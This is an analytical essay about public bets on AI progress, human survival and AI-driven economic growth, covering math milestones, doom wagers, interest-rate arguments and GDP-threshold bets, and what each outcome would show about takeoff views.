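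In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in discrete geometry that had been open for about eighty years. Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the result for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone*. Litt and eight other mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. However, this was a single paper, and it was not in number theory.

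Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If the bet's $100,000 limit also had to cover failures, OpenAI could have failed 49 times for every success and stayed within it.

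In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said that the event in the bet still hadn't happened but that he expected it very soon. The models were doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics, whereas he had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any of them. They still lacked many human skills, but their enormous knowledge made up for some of these, and others were easier to acquire than he had expected. He said that he would have liked to win the money but that it was probably better for science that he had lost.

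On 20 November 2026, less than four months after Litt conceded, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that one of the company's unreleased models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central forecast on Metaculus had been 2035 only days earlier. If Litt had not conceded, he would have had to decide whether this met his exception. The model had not worked entirely alone, since the mathematician had obtained the proof through careful and patient prompting.

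### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's probability from these odds.

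Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do: follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert's skill, namely writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer. The last four are at the limit of human ability:

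- writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction;
- writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so he needs it to reach at least one of the three prize-level achievements even if it can do everything else. A reader remarked that these achievements were closer to superintelligence than to AGI and that the terms favored Marcus. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

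Other terms help Brundage. An ability can count even if nobody has used it commercially, because an agreed panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible with about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A single system need not do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not be acceptable. Marcus and Brundage also narrowed the proof task after Litt raised concerns. The AI must translate twenty papers from different areas without a failure, but the papers must rely only on results already in the libraries of computer-checked mathematics or need only a limited amount of further reading.

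The bet is still open, with about a year to run. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The most striking progress since then has been in mathematics. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that an AI found two years later came with a certificate in Lean, which suggests that the translation task is within reach. Brundage could also argue that such a proof is a Nobel-level discovery, but the judges would have to accept a mathematical result as a scientific one and decide how much human help is too much. None of this shows that AI can write an award-winning novel or a long program without bugs.

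### What the sceptics relied on

None of the sceptics who lost is known to have based their bet on extrapolating a trend. Caplan used a base rate. Barnett, Vitor and Litt went mostly by how hard the task seemed, and Vassar's reasons are less clear. But except in Barnett's case, there was little data to extrapolate from. Caplan had a single exam mark at the time, Vitor had images from only one generation of models, and nobody had a long series of measurements for research mathematics. A trend forecaster could have warned them that AI was improving quickly, but probably couldn't have told them when it would meet the terms of their bets.

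People who bet against fast progress went wrong partly because they judged how hard a task was by how hard it is for people. A Romanian Master of Mathematics juror had warned Christiano in 2022 that a machine can reach a human standard without all the abilities that a person who reaches it normally has. This helped the optimists in nearly every bet that named a human achievement.

Criteria that required every detail to be right were harder to meet than even the optimists expected. Imagen could draw a llama and a bell long before any model put the bell on the llama's tail, and a model with a high average on MMLU could still score below 80% in some of the 57 subjects. Marcus and Brundage's terms include a criterion of this kind, "bug-free", which allows no mistakes. They also include "Nobel-caliber", which describes a human achievement that an AI might reach by an unexpected route.

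The four losses are also weaker evidence than four independent losses would be, because the same Olympiad result in July 2025 decided Vassar's bet, counted towards Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, and won Yudkowsky his bet with Christiano. The six bets leave out optimists who were wrong, such as the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025.

### Early concessions

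A sceptic can lose this kind of bet at any time but can win only at the deadline, so early tallies favour the optimists. Suppose ten sceptics each make a five-year bet, and AI reaches the bar after three years in five cases and never in the others. The optimists lead 5–0 after three years, but the score is 5–5 after five. Early concessions add to this bias by recording losses even sooner. Barnett conceded almost three years before the nearer of his two deadlines, and Litt more than three and a half years before his. Still, the sceptics will have lost four of these six bets even if Caplan and Marcus both win.

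Someone who concedes a bet believes they have lost, but they may be wrong. One of the people who had bet against Barnett and Besiroglu accepted payment but reserved the right to return it if the world unexpectedly turned out better. A concession is still more credible than a claim of victory, because the person conceding loses money. Alexander would have lost nothing if his readers had accepted his claim of victory in September 2022, which was premature by more than two years.

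Bettors also differ in how sure they have to be before they concede. Litt conceded when he thought he would lose very soon, and Barnett when he thought a loss highly probable. Caplan put his own chance of losing at 85–90% and did not concede, as the terms allowed. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) credits him with more than twenty public bets and no losses, but by Barnett's standard he would have had his first loss in 2023.

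## How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone cannot collect after winning. So the optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end. Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in 2017, and at least two more have followed.

### Three bets on human survival

Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the first moment of 1 January 2030. Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky drafted. If there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, Caplan wins. Other clauses cover the cause of the disaster and the doubtful cases:

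- Yudkowsky wins if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface and an AGI outside human control is using most of the universe's resources for things of little human value.
- Caplan wins if someone who specifically wanted to end the world did it with an AGI under their own control. He does not win if someone built an AGI, thought it was a great idea and turned it loose.
- In an ambiguous case, an agreed third party decides, mainly by looking at what is happening to those cosmic resources. But if people are still walking the Earth in their own bodies, Caplan has won.
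- If everyone seems to be alive and nobody knows of anything an AGI has done, Caplan wins, even if somebody argues that humanity lives in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving it.

The clauses about what causes the end of the world affect who is recorded as the winner more than who gets paid. If a tyrant used an obedient AI to kill everyone, Caplan would win, but nobody would be alive to pay him. He said he would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

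Yudkowsky asked Caplan to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". This was a condition of the bet. In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet on the outcome he least wanted. He stressed that this was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance", though survival until 2030 felt to him like the most he could reasonably ask for.

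A much larger bet runs to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) explains that he had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to prefer animal welfare. He thought he could raise money for animal welfare by betting with someone very worried about AI. He chose Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who expected AGI within five years and thought it had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

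Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation from April 2024 to December 2027. The bet covers extinction from any cause. In December 2027, Grilo will decide whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. If he can't decide, for instance because he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time of the bet was The Humane League, an animal charity.

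In 2026 Colbourn also took Yudkowsky's side of the original bet. Caplan (2026) announced on 21 April that he had paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn would repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 1 January 2030. Nobody else had tried to make the same bet with Caplan in the nine years between the two bets.

### How sure does the pessimist have to be?

In all three bets the pessimist repays twice what he received. Suppose he receives $1 now and repays $2 after *T* years if the world survives. Let *p* be his probability of doom and *r* his real discount rate, which is how much less he values money, after inflation, for each year he has to wait. The repayment then costs him, on average and in today's money, 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. He breaks even when this equals the $1 he received, which happens at

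*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2.

With no discounting, Yudkowsky needs to think doom 50% likely to break even. At a real interest rate of 2% over 13 years, (1 + *r*)^*T* is 1.29, and the break-even probability falls to about 35%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, because money earning that rate doubles in 13 years. Caplan therefore regarded the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

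| Bet | Length in years | Optimist's real return if repaid | Break-even doom at 2% | Break-even doom at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 | 20.8% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | 3.7 | 20.6% a year | 46% | 40% |

The later bets require more confidence because the same repayment comes much sooner. At 2% a year, a $200 debt due in 13 years is worth $155 in today's money, while one due in 3.7 years is worth $186. The difference in annual risk is even greater. A 35% chance of doom over 13 years is about 3.3% a year, while 46% over 3.7 years is about 15% a year.

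Suppose someone accepted the 2017 terms while putting the chance of doom at exactly 35%, with the risk spread evenly over the years. By April 2026 he would have put the chance of doom in the time left at 12%. To join Colbourn's bet, he would have needed odds of doom about 6.5 times as high. Caplan argued that AI's rapid progress should make his defeat even more foreseeable to pessimists in 2026 than in 2017. That may be true, but they also had to be much more pessimistic for the bet to be worth taking.

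The discount rate matters less over such a short period. The ten-year real yield on American government bonds was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). At that rate the break-even probability for the 2026 bet is 44%.

Grilo did the same calculation from the optimist's side. He expected global shares to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn his €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average. Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so he thought extinction before the deadline was slightly less than 50% likely. Grilo concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little money. But that ignores interest. At a discount rate of 2%, any probability of extinction above 46% would give Colbourn an expected profit.

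### Is it only a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 for 13 years at a real rate of 2%, he would have owed about $129 instead of $200 if the world survived, and nothing if it ended. That loan would have been better for him whether he thought the chance of doom was 1% or 99%. We can therefore use the break-even formula to infer beliefs only for people who cannot borrow any more on better terms than the bet.

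Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, told Colbourn that his bet was a bad one for this reason. Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, and he feared the rate might go above 15%. Even 15% is cheaper than the bet, but the lender holds the cryptocurrency and can sell it if its price falls. Grilo advised borrowing until another loan would cost as much as the bet, and then betting as well.

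Colbourn preferred a bet to a bank loan mainly because a bet would show how serious he was. A loan would not have started a long public discussion of extinction. One reader disliked this because it is harder to tell from bets what people believe when some accept a poor financial deal for the publicity.

The optimist also has to worry about default. A reader of Caplan's blog suggested that the risk of Yudkowsky failing to pay was connected to his belief in doom, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep money for afterwards. In 2017, at a discount rate of 2%, Caplan needed at least a 65% chance of repayment to break even, even if he was certain that the world would survive. In 2026 he needed only 54%, because he stood to double his money much sooner. Grilo expected to get 90% of the potential benefits of his bet.

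Collateral would protect the optimist, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Stein-Perlman said that Colbourn would do better to donate his own €10,000. Colbourn replied that he meant to hold about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. That answer is reasonable only for someone with his degree of doubt. A person who is certain of doom has no reason to keep anything for the repayment, so a prudent optimist wouldn't bet with him. In practice, Colbourn relied on his reputation. He had heard that a contract pledging his house as security probably couldn't be enforced.

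### What is the money worth before the end?

The formula assumes that a dollar is as useful to the pessimist before doom as after survival. If he has nothing he wants to buy in the last few years, being paid early does him little good. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not take out long-term loans until timelines were "even blatantly shorter" and there was something useful to do with the money.

If money now is only half as useful to the pessimist as money later, his break-even probability in the 2026 bet, at 2%, rises from 46% to 73%. If money now is twice as useful, he should accept even when he is certain that the world will survive. Colbourn said the second case applied to him, because he believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028. It might even help prevent the disaster. His acceptance is therefore consistent with almost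 any probability of doom, and readers know his estimate only because he also stated it.

A pessimist could bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. If he won, he would expect to live long enough to spend the money. But the bet would test a forecast about politics, and anyone who took the other side would gain a small reason to oppose the moratorium.

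### Are pessimists who don't borrow insincere?

One reader of the 2017 post mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the fate of the world with a sum that was trivial relative to the bettors' incomes. The complaint is fair for a $100 bet but weaker for one of €10,000, and Colbourn offered to go as high as $250,000, selling a rental house if he lost. Several readers offered to bet against him, one for up to six figures. He said the hard part of arranging more bets was guaranteeing that he would pay.

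Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and that doomers would obviously do so if they took their own view seriously.

A simple example shows how much borrowing a belief in doom would justify. Suppose someone will earn $100,000 this year and $100,000 next year, can borrow without interest, and gets the same extra satisfaction from every doubling of his spending. If he is sure he will survive, he should spend $100,000 each year. If he puts the chance of doom before next year at 10%, he should spend about $105,000 this year, and at 50%, about $133,000. Interest would reduce both amounts. A pessimist who thinks he may well survive has to plan to repay the debt, so "massive" borrowing makes sense only for someone nearly certain of doom.

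Still, Caplan is right that beliefs of this kind should have some effect on how people handle money, and a pessimist who saves as much as his neighbours should be able to explain why. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite a few studies from the Cold War in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. They also cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

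### Do interest rates show what investors believe?

If enough people acted on such fears, interest rates would rise. A lender who wants 2% a year for waiting, and thinks there is a 3.3% chance each year that nobody will be left to repay him, has to charge about 5.5%, the same annual return Caplan gets from the 2017 bet. Chow and colleagues argued in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates therefore reflect what investors expect from AI. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make them much richer soon, because they would have less reason to save.

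They used a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who expected transformative AI soon could borrow at low rates or bet on rates rising.

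The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), presents evidence from four countries that higher real rates come before faster growth. There is no comparable evidence on extinction risk because nobody has a record of how it has changed over time, so for that half of the argument the paper relies on individual cases like Huntington's disease.

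Yudkowsky objected to the argument because knowing for certain that the world would end in 2030 would give you a reason not to save for retirement, but not necessarily a way to make money. A trader with unusual foresight moves a price today because he expects to profit when other people come to agree with him. If AI kills everyone without much warning, he never gets the chance to collect. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone can predict how interest rates will respond to strange events, and suggested that readers try to work out what real rates should have done in the Covid pandemic before looking up what they did.

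Jakob (2023) argues in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* that an investor who expects the end of the world can spend more on himself, but even the richest cannot spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. That would require perhaps tens of millions of people to change their habits. He therefore thinks interest rates reflect the views of the upper middle class more than those of the best-informed investors.

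These objections are strong for bets on extinction but weaker for bets on growth. A boom that builds over several years would pay investors while money still mattered to them, so low interest rates in 2022 were some evidence that few people with money expected a boom. But Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to new products that people badly wanted, such as extra decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them.

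Chow and colleagues argued that their reasoning applies to both fast and slow takeoffs. If their critics are right, the speed matters, because only a slow takeoff gives investors time to agree on what is happening and traders time to spend their profits. Low interest rates would then be very weak evidence against the sudden catastrophe that Yudkowsky expects.

Real rates have risen since the argument appeared. The ten-year American rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.92% by November 2026. The timing of the rise does not fit the explanation that investors were starting to take AI seriously. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied four estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many such estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but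 the four they studied fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means each release lowered investors' expectations of growth, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make investors less worried about extinction. Other explanations are that AI moves wealth to rich households, which save more of it, or that it improves the government's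 finances and makes its bonds safer. Until economists can tell which explanation is right, nobody can use bond yields to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### What would survival to 2030 prove?

If people are still alive on Earth on 1 January 2030, Caplan will have won both bets. How much anyone should learn from this depends on the probability of survival the pessimist gave. Caplan treats survival as practically certain, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is 1 divided by that probability.

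| Pessimist's probability of doom | Likelihood ratio after survival | Bits for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |

If the world survives, a forecaster who expected survival gains one bit over an opponent who gave doom a 50% chance, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad. The gain is almost nothing if the opponent gave doom 10%, although that would be an alarming risk. Yudkowsky gave no probability in 2017 and said the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view, so it would be unfair to score him at the break-even figure of 35%. Colbourn's bet with Grilo is easier to score because Colbourn gave a median date close to the deadline. Grilo will gain about one bit if both are alive in January 2028.

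Extinction would be far stronger evidence in the other direction. Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year comes to about one in 2.7 million over the length of his bet, so extinction in that time would give a likelihood ratio of more than a million in Colbourn's favour, or about 20 bits. But nobody would be alive to see that result. The sceptic will therefore have won every bet of this kind that anyone sees settled, whether the true risk is one in ten million a year or one in ten.

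A series of failed forecasts can still count against pessimists. Someone who gives doom a 50% chance in each of five successive periods, and survives them all, falls behind the sceptic by a factor of 32, compared with only 1.7 for someone who gives it 10% each time.

Survival would be even weaker evidence about takeoff, because an ordinary 2029 would fit both Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's. People could be alive in 2030 because AI progress had stalled, because developers had made powerful AI safe, or because a fast takeoff was still a year away.

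An older, smaller bet comes closer to testing how dangerous AI is, separately from when it arrives. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, a reader who posts as entirelyuseless said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even on average if the chance of that were 1%. The bet has no deadline, so he cannot lose it just because AI takes longer than he expected.

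## Can a bet on the economy separate the takeoff views?

A bet on economic growth can test whether a slow takeoff has begun by a given date, but it can barely test for a sudden one. If AI killed everyone without warning, the growth figures up to that day could look the same as if AI had changed very little. Most people who have made such bets disagree about whether growth will speed up soon, which is a different question from how abrupt the change will be.

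Economic growth looks like the natural thing to bet on, because Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If he is right, the statistics will show years of acceleration while people are still in control. Yudkowsky expects growth of a few percent a year until the world ends. Governments already measure output, and after a four-year doubling both men would probably still be alive to settle the bet.

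### Christiano's offer

Christiano proposed a bet on economic growth in 2022, in the comments under his terms for the Olympiad bet. Yudkowsky had just reminded readers that he agreed to the Olympiad question only after naming several events he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. One was the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends, and Christiano said he was happy to bet on something like that.

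He gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year, after inflation, for four consecutive years before 2045. For the growth to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that the growth came from automation rather than something like recovery after a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, far below the doubling in Christiano's own definition, and he still thought the economy would probably not reach that threshold. He would have given a higher probability without the deadline.

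Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, so Christiano suggested paying him as soon as the end seemed too close for four years of growth to happen first. That might be the case if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that AI research by AIs would lead to a singularity first. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out right before the end on fairly arbitrary conditions. Dropping the deadline would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Christiano was open to better terms, but the two never agreed on any.

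His offer would have been a better test of takeoff than any of the later growth bets, because four good years in a row would have supported Christiano's view and a sudden leap would have supported Yudkowsky's. Suppose Yudkowsky had put the chance of the four-year boom at 5%. A boom would then have favored Christiano by a likelihood ratio of five, or 2.3 bits, more than twice what Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad. Without a boom, Yudkowsky would have gained about a third of a bit, and he would have had to wait until 2045 for it.

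### Fifteen percent in a year

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of the largest open growth bet, which dates from August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie, and another $100,000 against $25,000 from Tom Cohen. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen are betting on fast growth at 4 to 1, so they would break even on average if its probability were 20%.

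They win if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Output per person grew at roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, so it would have to grow about as much in one year as it normally does in seven.

Because the bet measures growth from the previous peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and climbs back to 102 a year later. That is a rise of 16% in a year, but only 2% above the old peak, so Moll and Ho would still be winning.

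Under another clause, only human beings count as people. If output rose 30% while statisticians added 100 million AI systems to a population of 350 million, official output per head would rise by only 1%, but MacAskill's side would still win because the bet would divide output by the number of humans.

The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes American GDP figures, reports a quarter that qualifies. If no quarter has qualified when the agency first publishes figures for the end of 2033, Moll and Ho win. If a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the agency's third estimate. Later revisions won't reopen the bet. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honour and reputation.

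In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Alex Tabarrok sided with Moll. He had previously called a bet a tax on bullshit, but wrote that he didn't think either side was bullshitting in this case, and he considered the disagreement genuine and important.

### Why would growth explode?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used a higher threshold in its report on explosive growth, which it defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. Open Philanthropy explains both facts with one theory. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began having fewer children,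 so extra output no longer led to extra workers.

AI could restore that loop if it can do people's work. Matthew Barnett, who by then was betting on fast progress, argued that companies can build computers much faster than parents can raise children, and can copy software very cheaply. In 2023 he made bets based on this argument, first with Ted Sanders and then with Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett wins the bet with Caplan if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. The odds are 4 to 1, as in Moll's bet, but the growth threshold is higher and the bet runs for almost twenty years.

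Caplan answered that any technology faces hundreds of real-world bottlenecks. He thought political ones were especially hard to remove, and asked how output could more than double in a year when builders can wait a decade for permits. But the bet requires a rise of only 30%, so Caplan was arguing against a stronger claim than Barnett needs. Barnett might reply that an AI could persuade the regulators, but Caplan thinks there is a limit to how persuasive anything can be. One of his readers suggested that countries that refused to be persuaded could lose out to those that were.

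This disagreement remains even if AI can do nearly every job. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI does the vast majority of the tasks that people do now. His opponent, Matt, puts it at 10% to 20%. A bettor who accepted the 65% and thought explosive growth would meet Moll's terms would break even on MacAskill's side if the automation had a 31% chance of arriving in time. With Matt's range, he shouldn't take that side even if the automation were certain, unless he thought milder growth would reach 15%.

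### What each view of takeoff implies for the bet

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is a party to Moll's bet, but their views imply different things about it.

| View | Growth in output per person | Is the 15% condition met? | What happens to the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | About 2% a year | No | Moll and Ho collect in 2034 |
| Slow takeoff | Rises over several years | Yes, if growth reaches 15% by the end of 2033 | MacAskill's side collects if it does, Moll and Ho if it doesn't |
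| Fast takeoff, people survive | About 2% a year, then a leap | Yes, if the leap shows up in official figures by the end of 2033 | MacAskill's side collects if it does, Moll and Ho if it doesn't |
| Fast takeoff, everyone dies | About 2% a year until the end | No | Nobody collects if the end comes before 2034; after that, Moll and Ho already have |

Normal growth and sudden extinction would both leave the condition unmet. Suppose the condition has a 40% chance of being met in time under slow takeoff, and almost none under the other two views. If 2034 arrives without a qualifying quarter, the odds of normal growth against slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 0.7 bits, and so should the odds of Yudkowsky's view against slow takeoff. The odds between normal growth and Yudkowsky's view would not change, apart from any evidence that human survival itself provides. A win for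 Moll would therefore be mild evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano, even though Moll is betting that nothing dramatic will happen.

A win for MacAskill would be strong evidence against normal growth, but it wouldn't show which kind of takeoff had occurred. Growth of 4%, 7%, 11% and then 15% would settle the bet the same way as 2%, 2%, 2% and then 15%. The quarterly figures would show the difference, but the bet depends only on whether growth passes the agreed threshold.

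The bet's outcome depends as much on the deadline as on the shape of the growth path. Suppose growth per person is 2% in 2027 and the rate rises by half every year. It reaches 15% in 2032, and MacAskill's side wins. If the same acceleration starts two years later, growth is only about 10% in 2033, and Moll's side wins even though a slow takeoff is under way.

Extinction also changes what the odds imply about the bettors' beliefs. Someone who put the chance of qualifying growth at 10%, extinction before the bet settles at 50% and ordinary growth at 40% would break even on MacAskill's side. That person would have a 10% chance of winning $4 and a 40% chance of losing $1, and no money would change hands after an extinction. The 20% is therefore the probability of qualifying growth given that somebody is alive to pay. The end-of-the-world bets avoid this problem by having the optimist pay first,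 but here nobody pays until the result is known.

### How long the economy might lag behind

Growth bets test how quickly people put AI to use as well as how quickly it improves. That was the main difficulty in a bet that the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander in February 2026. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the offer, which was $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy in three years. DeBoer would win if the American economy was still "normal" on 14 February 2029, and he would lose if even one of seventeen conditions failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them:

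- Work: unemployment is no higher than 18%, at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force, and no occupational category has lost half its jobs.
- Growth: real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years.
- Prices and shares: the S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level, and inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year.
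- Companies: the median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%, and the five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value.
- Office workers: employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35%, and combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers by no more than 45%. Real median pay in computer and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60%, and graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school.
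- Inequality: the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is below 0.60. The top 1% receive less than 35% of income, the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth, and median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean.

DeBoer chose economic indicators because AGI has no scientific definition, and he thought vague terms let AI's promoters change what counts as success. Critics replied that the range he counted as "normal" was absurdly wide. GDP could grow 10% a year for three years, close to the pace in Christiano's offer, and still be within it. But growth like that would probably exceed the bet's limit on productivity unless many more people went to work.

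DeBoer explained the wide ranges in a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*. American unemployment had reached 15% about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he found it hard to set limits that another such disaster wouldn't break. The condition on occupational categories, by contrast, could be too easy to break. If it covers narrow occupations, deBoer could lose because half of the country's interpreters and translators had lost their jobs, even if the rest of the economy didn't change.

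Traders on Manifold gave all seventeen conditions a 60% chance of holding in February 2026. A commenter on a second Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, put the individual conditions at 87–92%. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, all seventeen would hold only 17% of the time. The two estimates are roughly consistent only if the conditions tend to fail together, as they would in a depression or a takeoff.

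Alexander didn't accept three years and suggested ten, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He added that the internet and the smartphone had changed daily life while American growth stayed close to its mid-1990s pace. The two never agreed on terms.

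The charge of retreating looks unfair, given the forecasts Alexander has since published in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He then expects a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If the two timings are independent, the chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by February 2029 is about 6% at most. DeBoer could still have lost the bet because of a smaller disruption, but Alexander had little reason to want it at even odds. The economist Arnold Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, and expected many or all of his benchmarks to be breached within six or eight.

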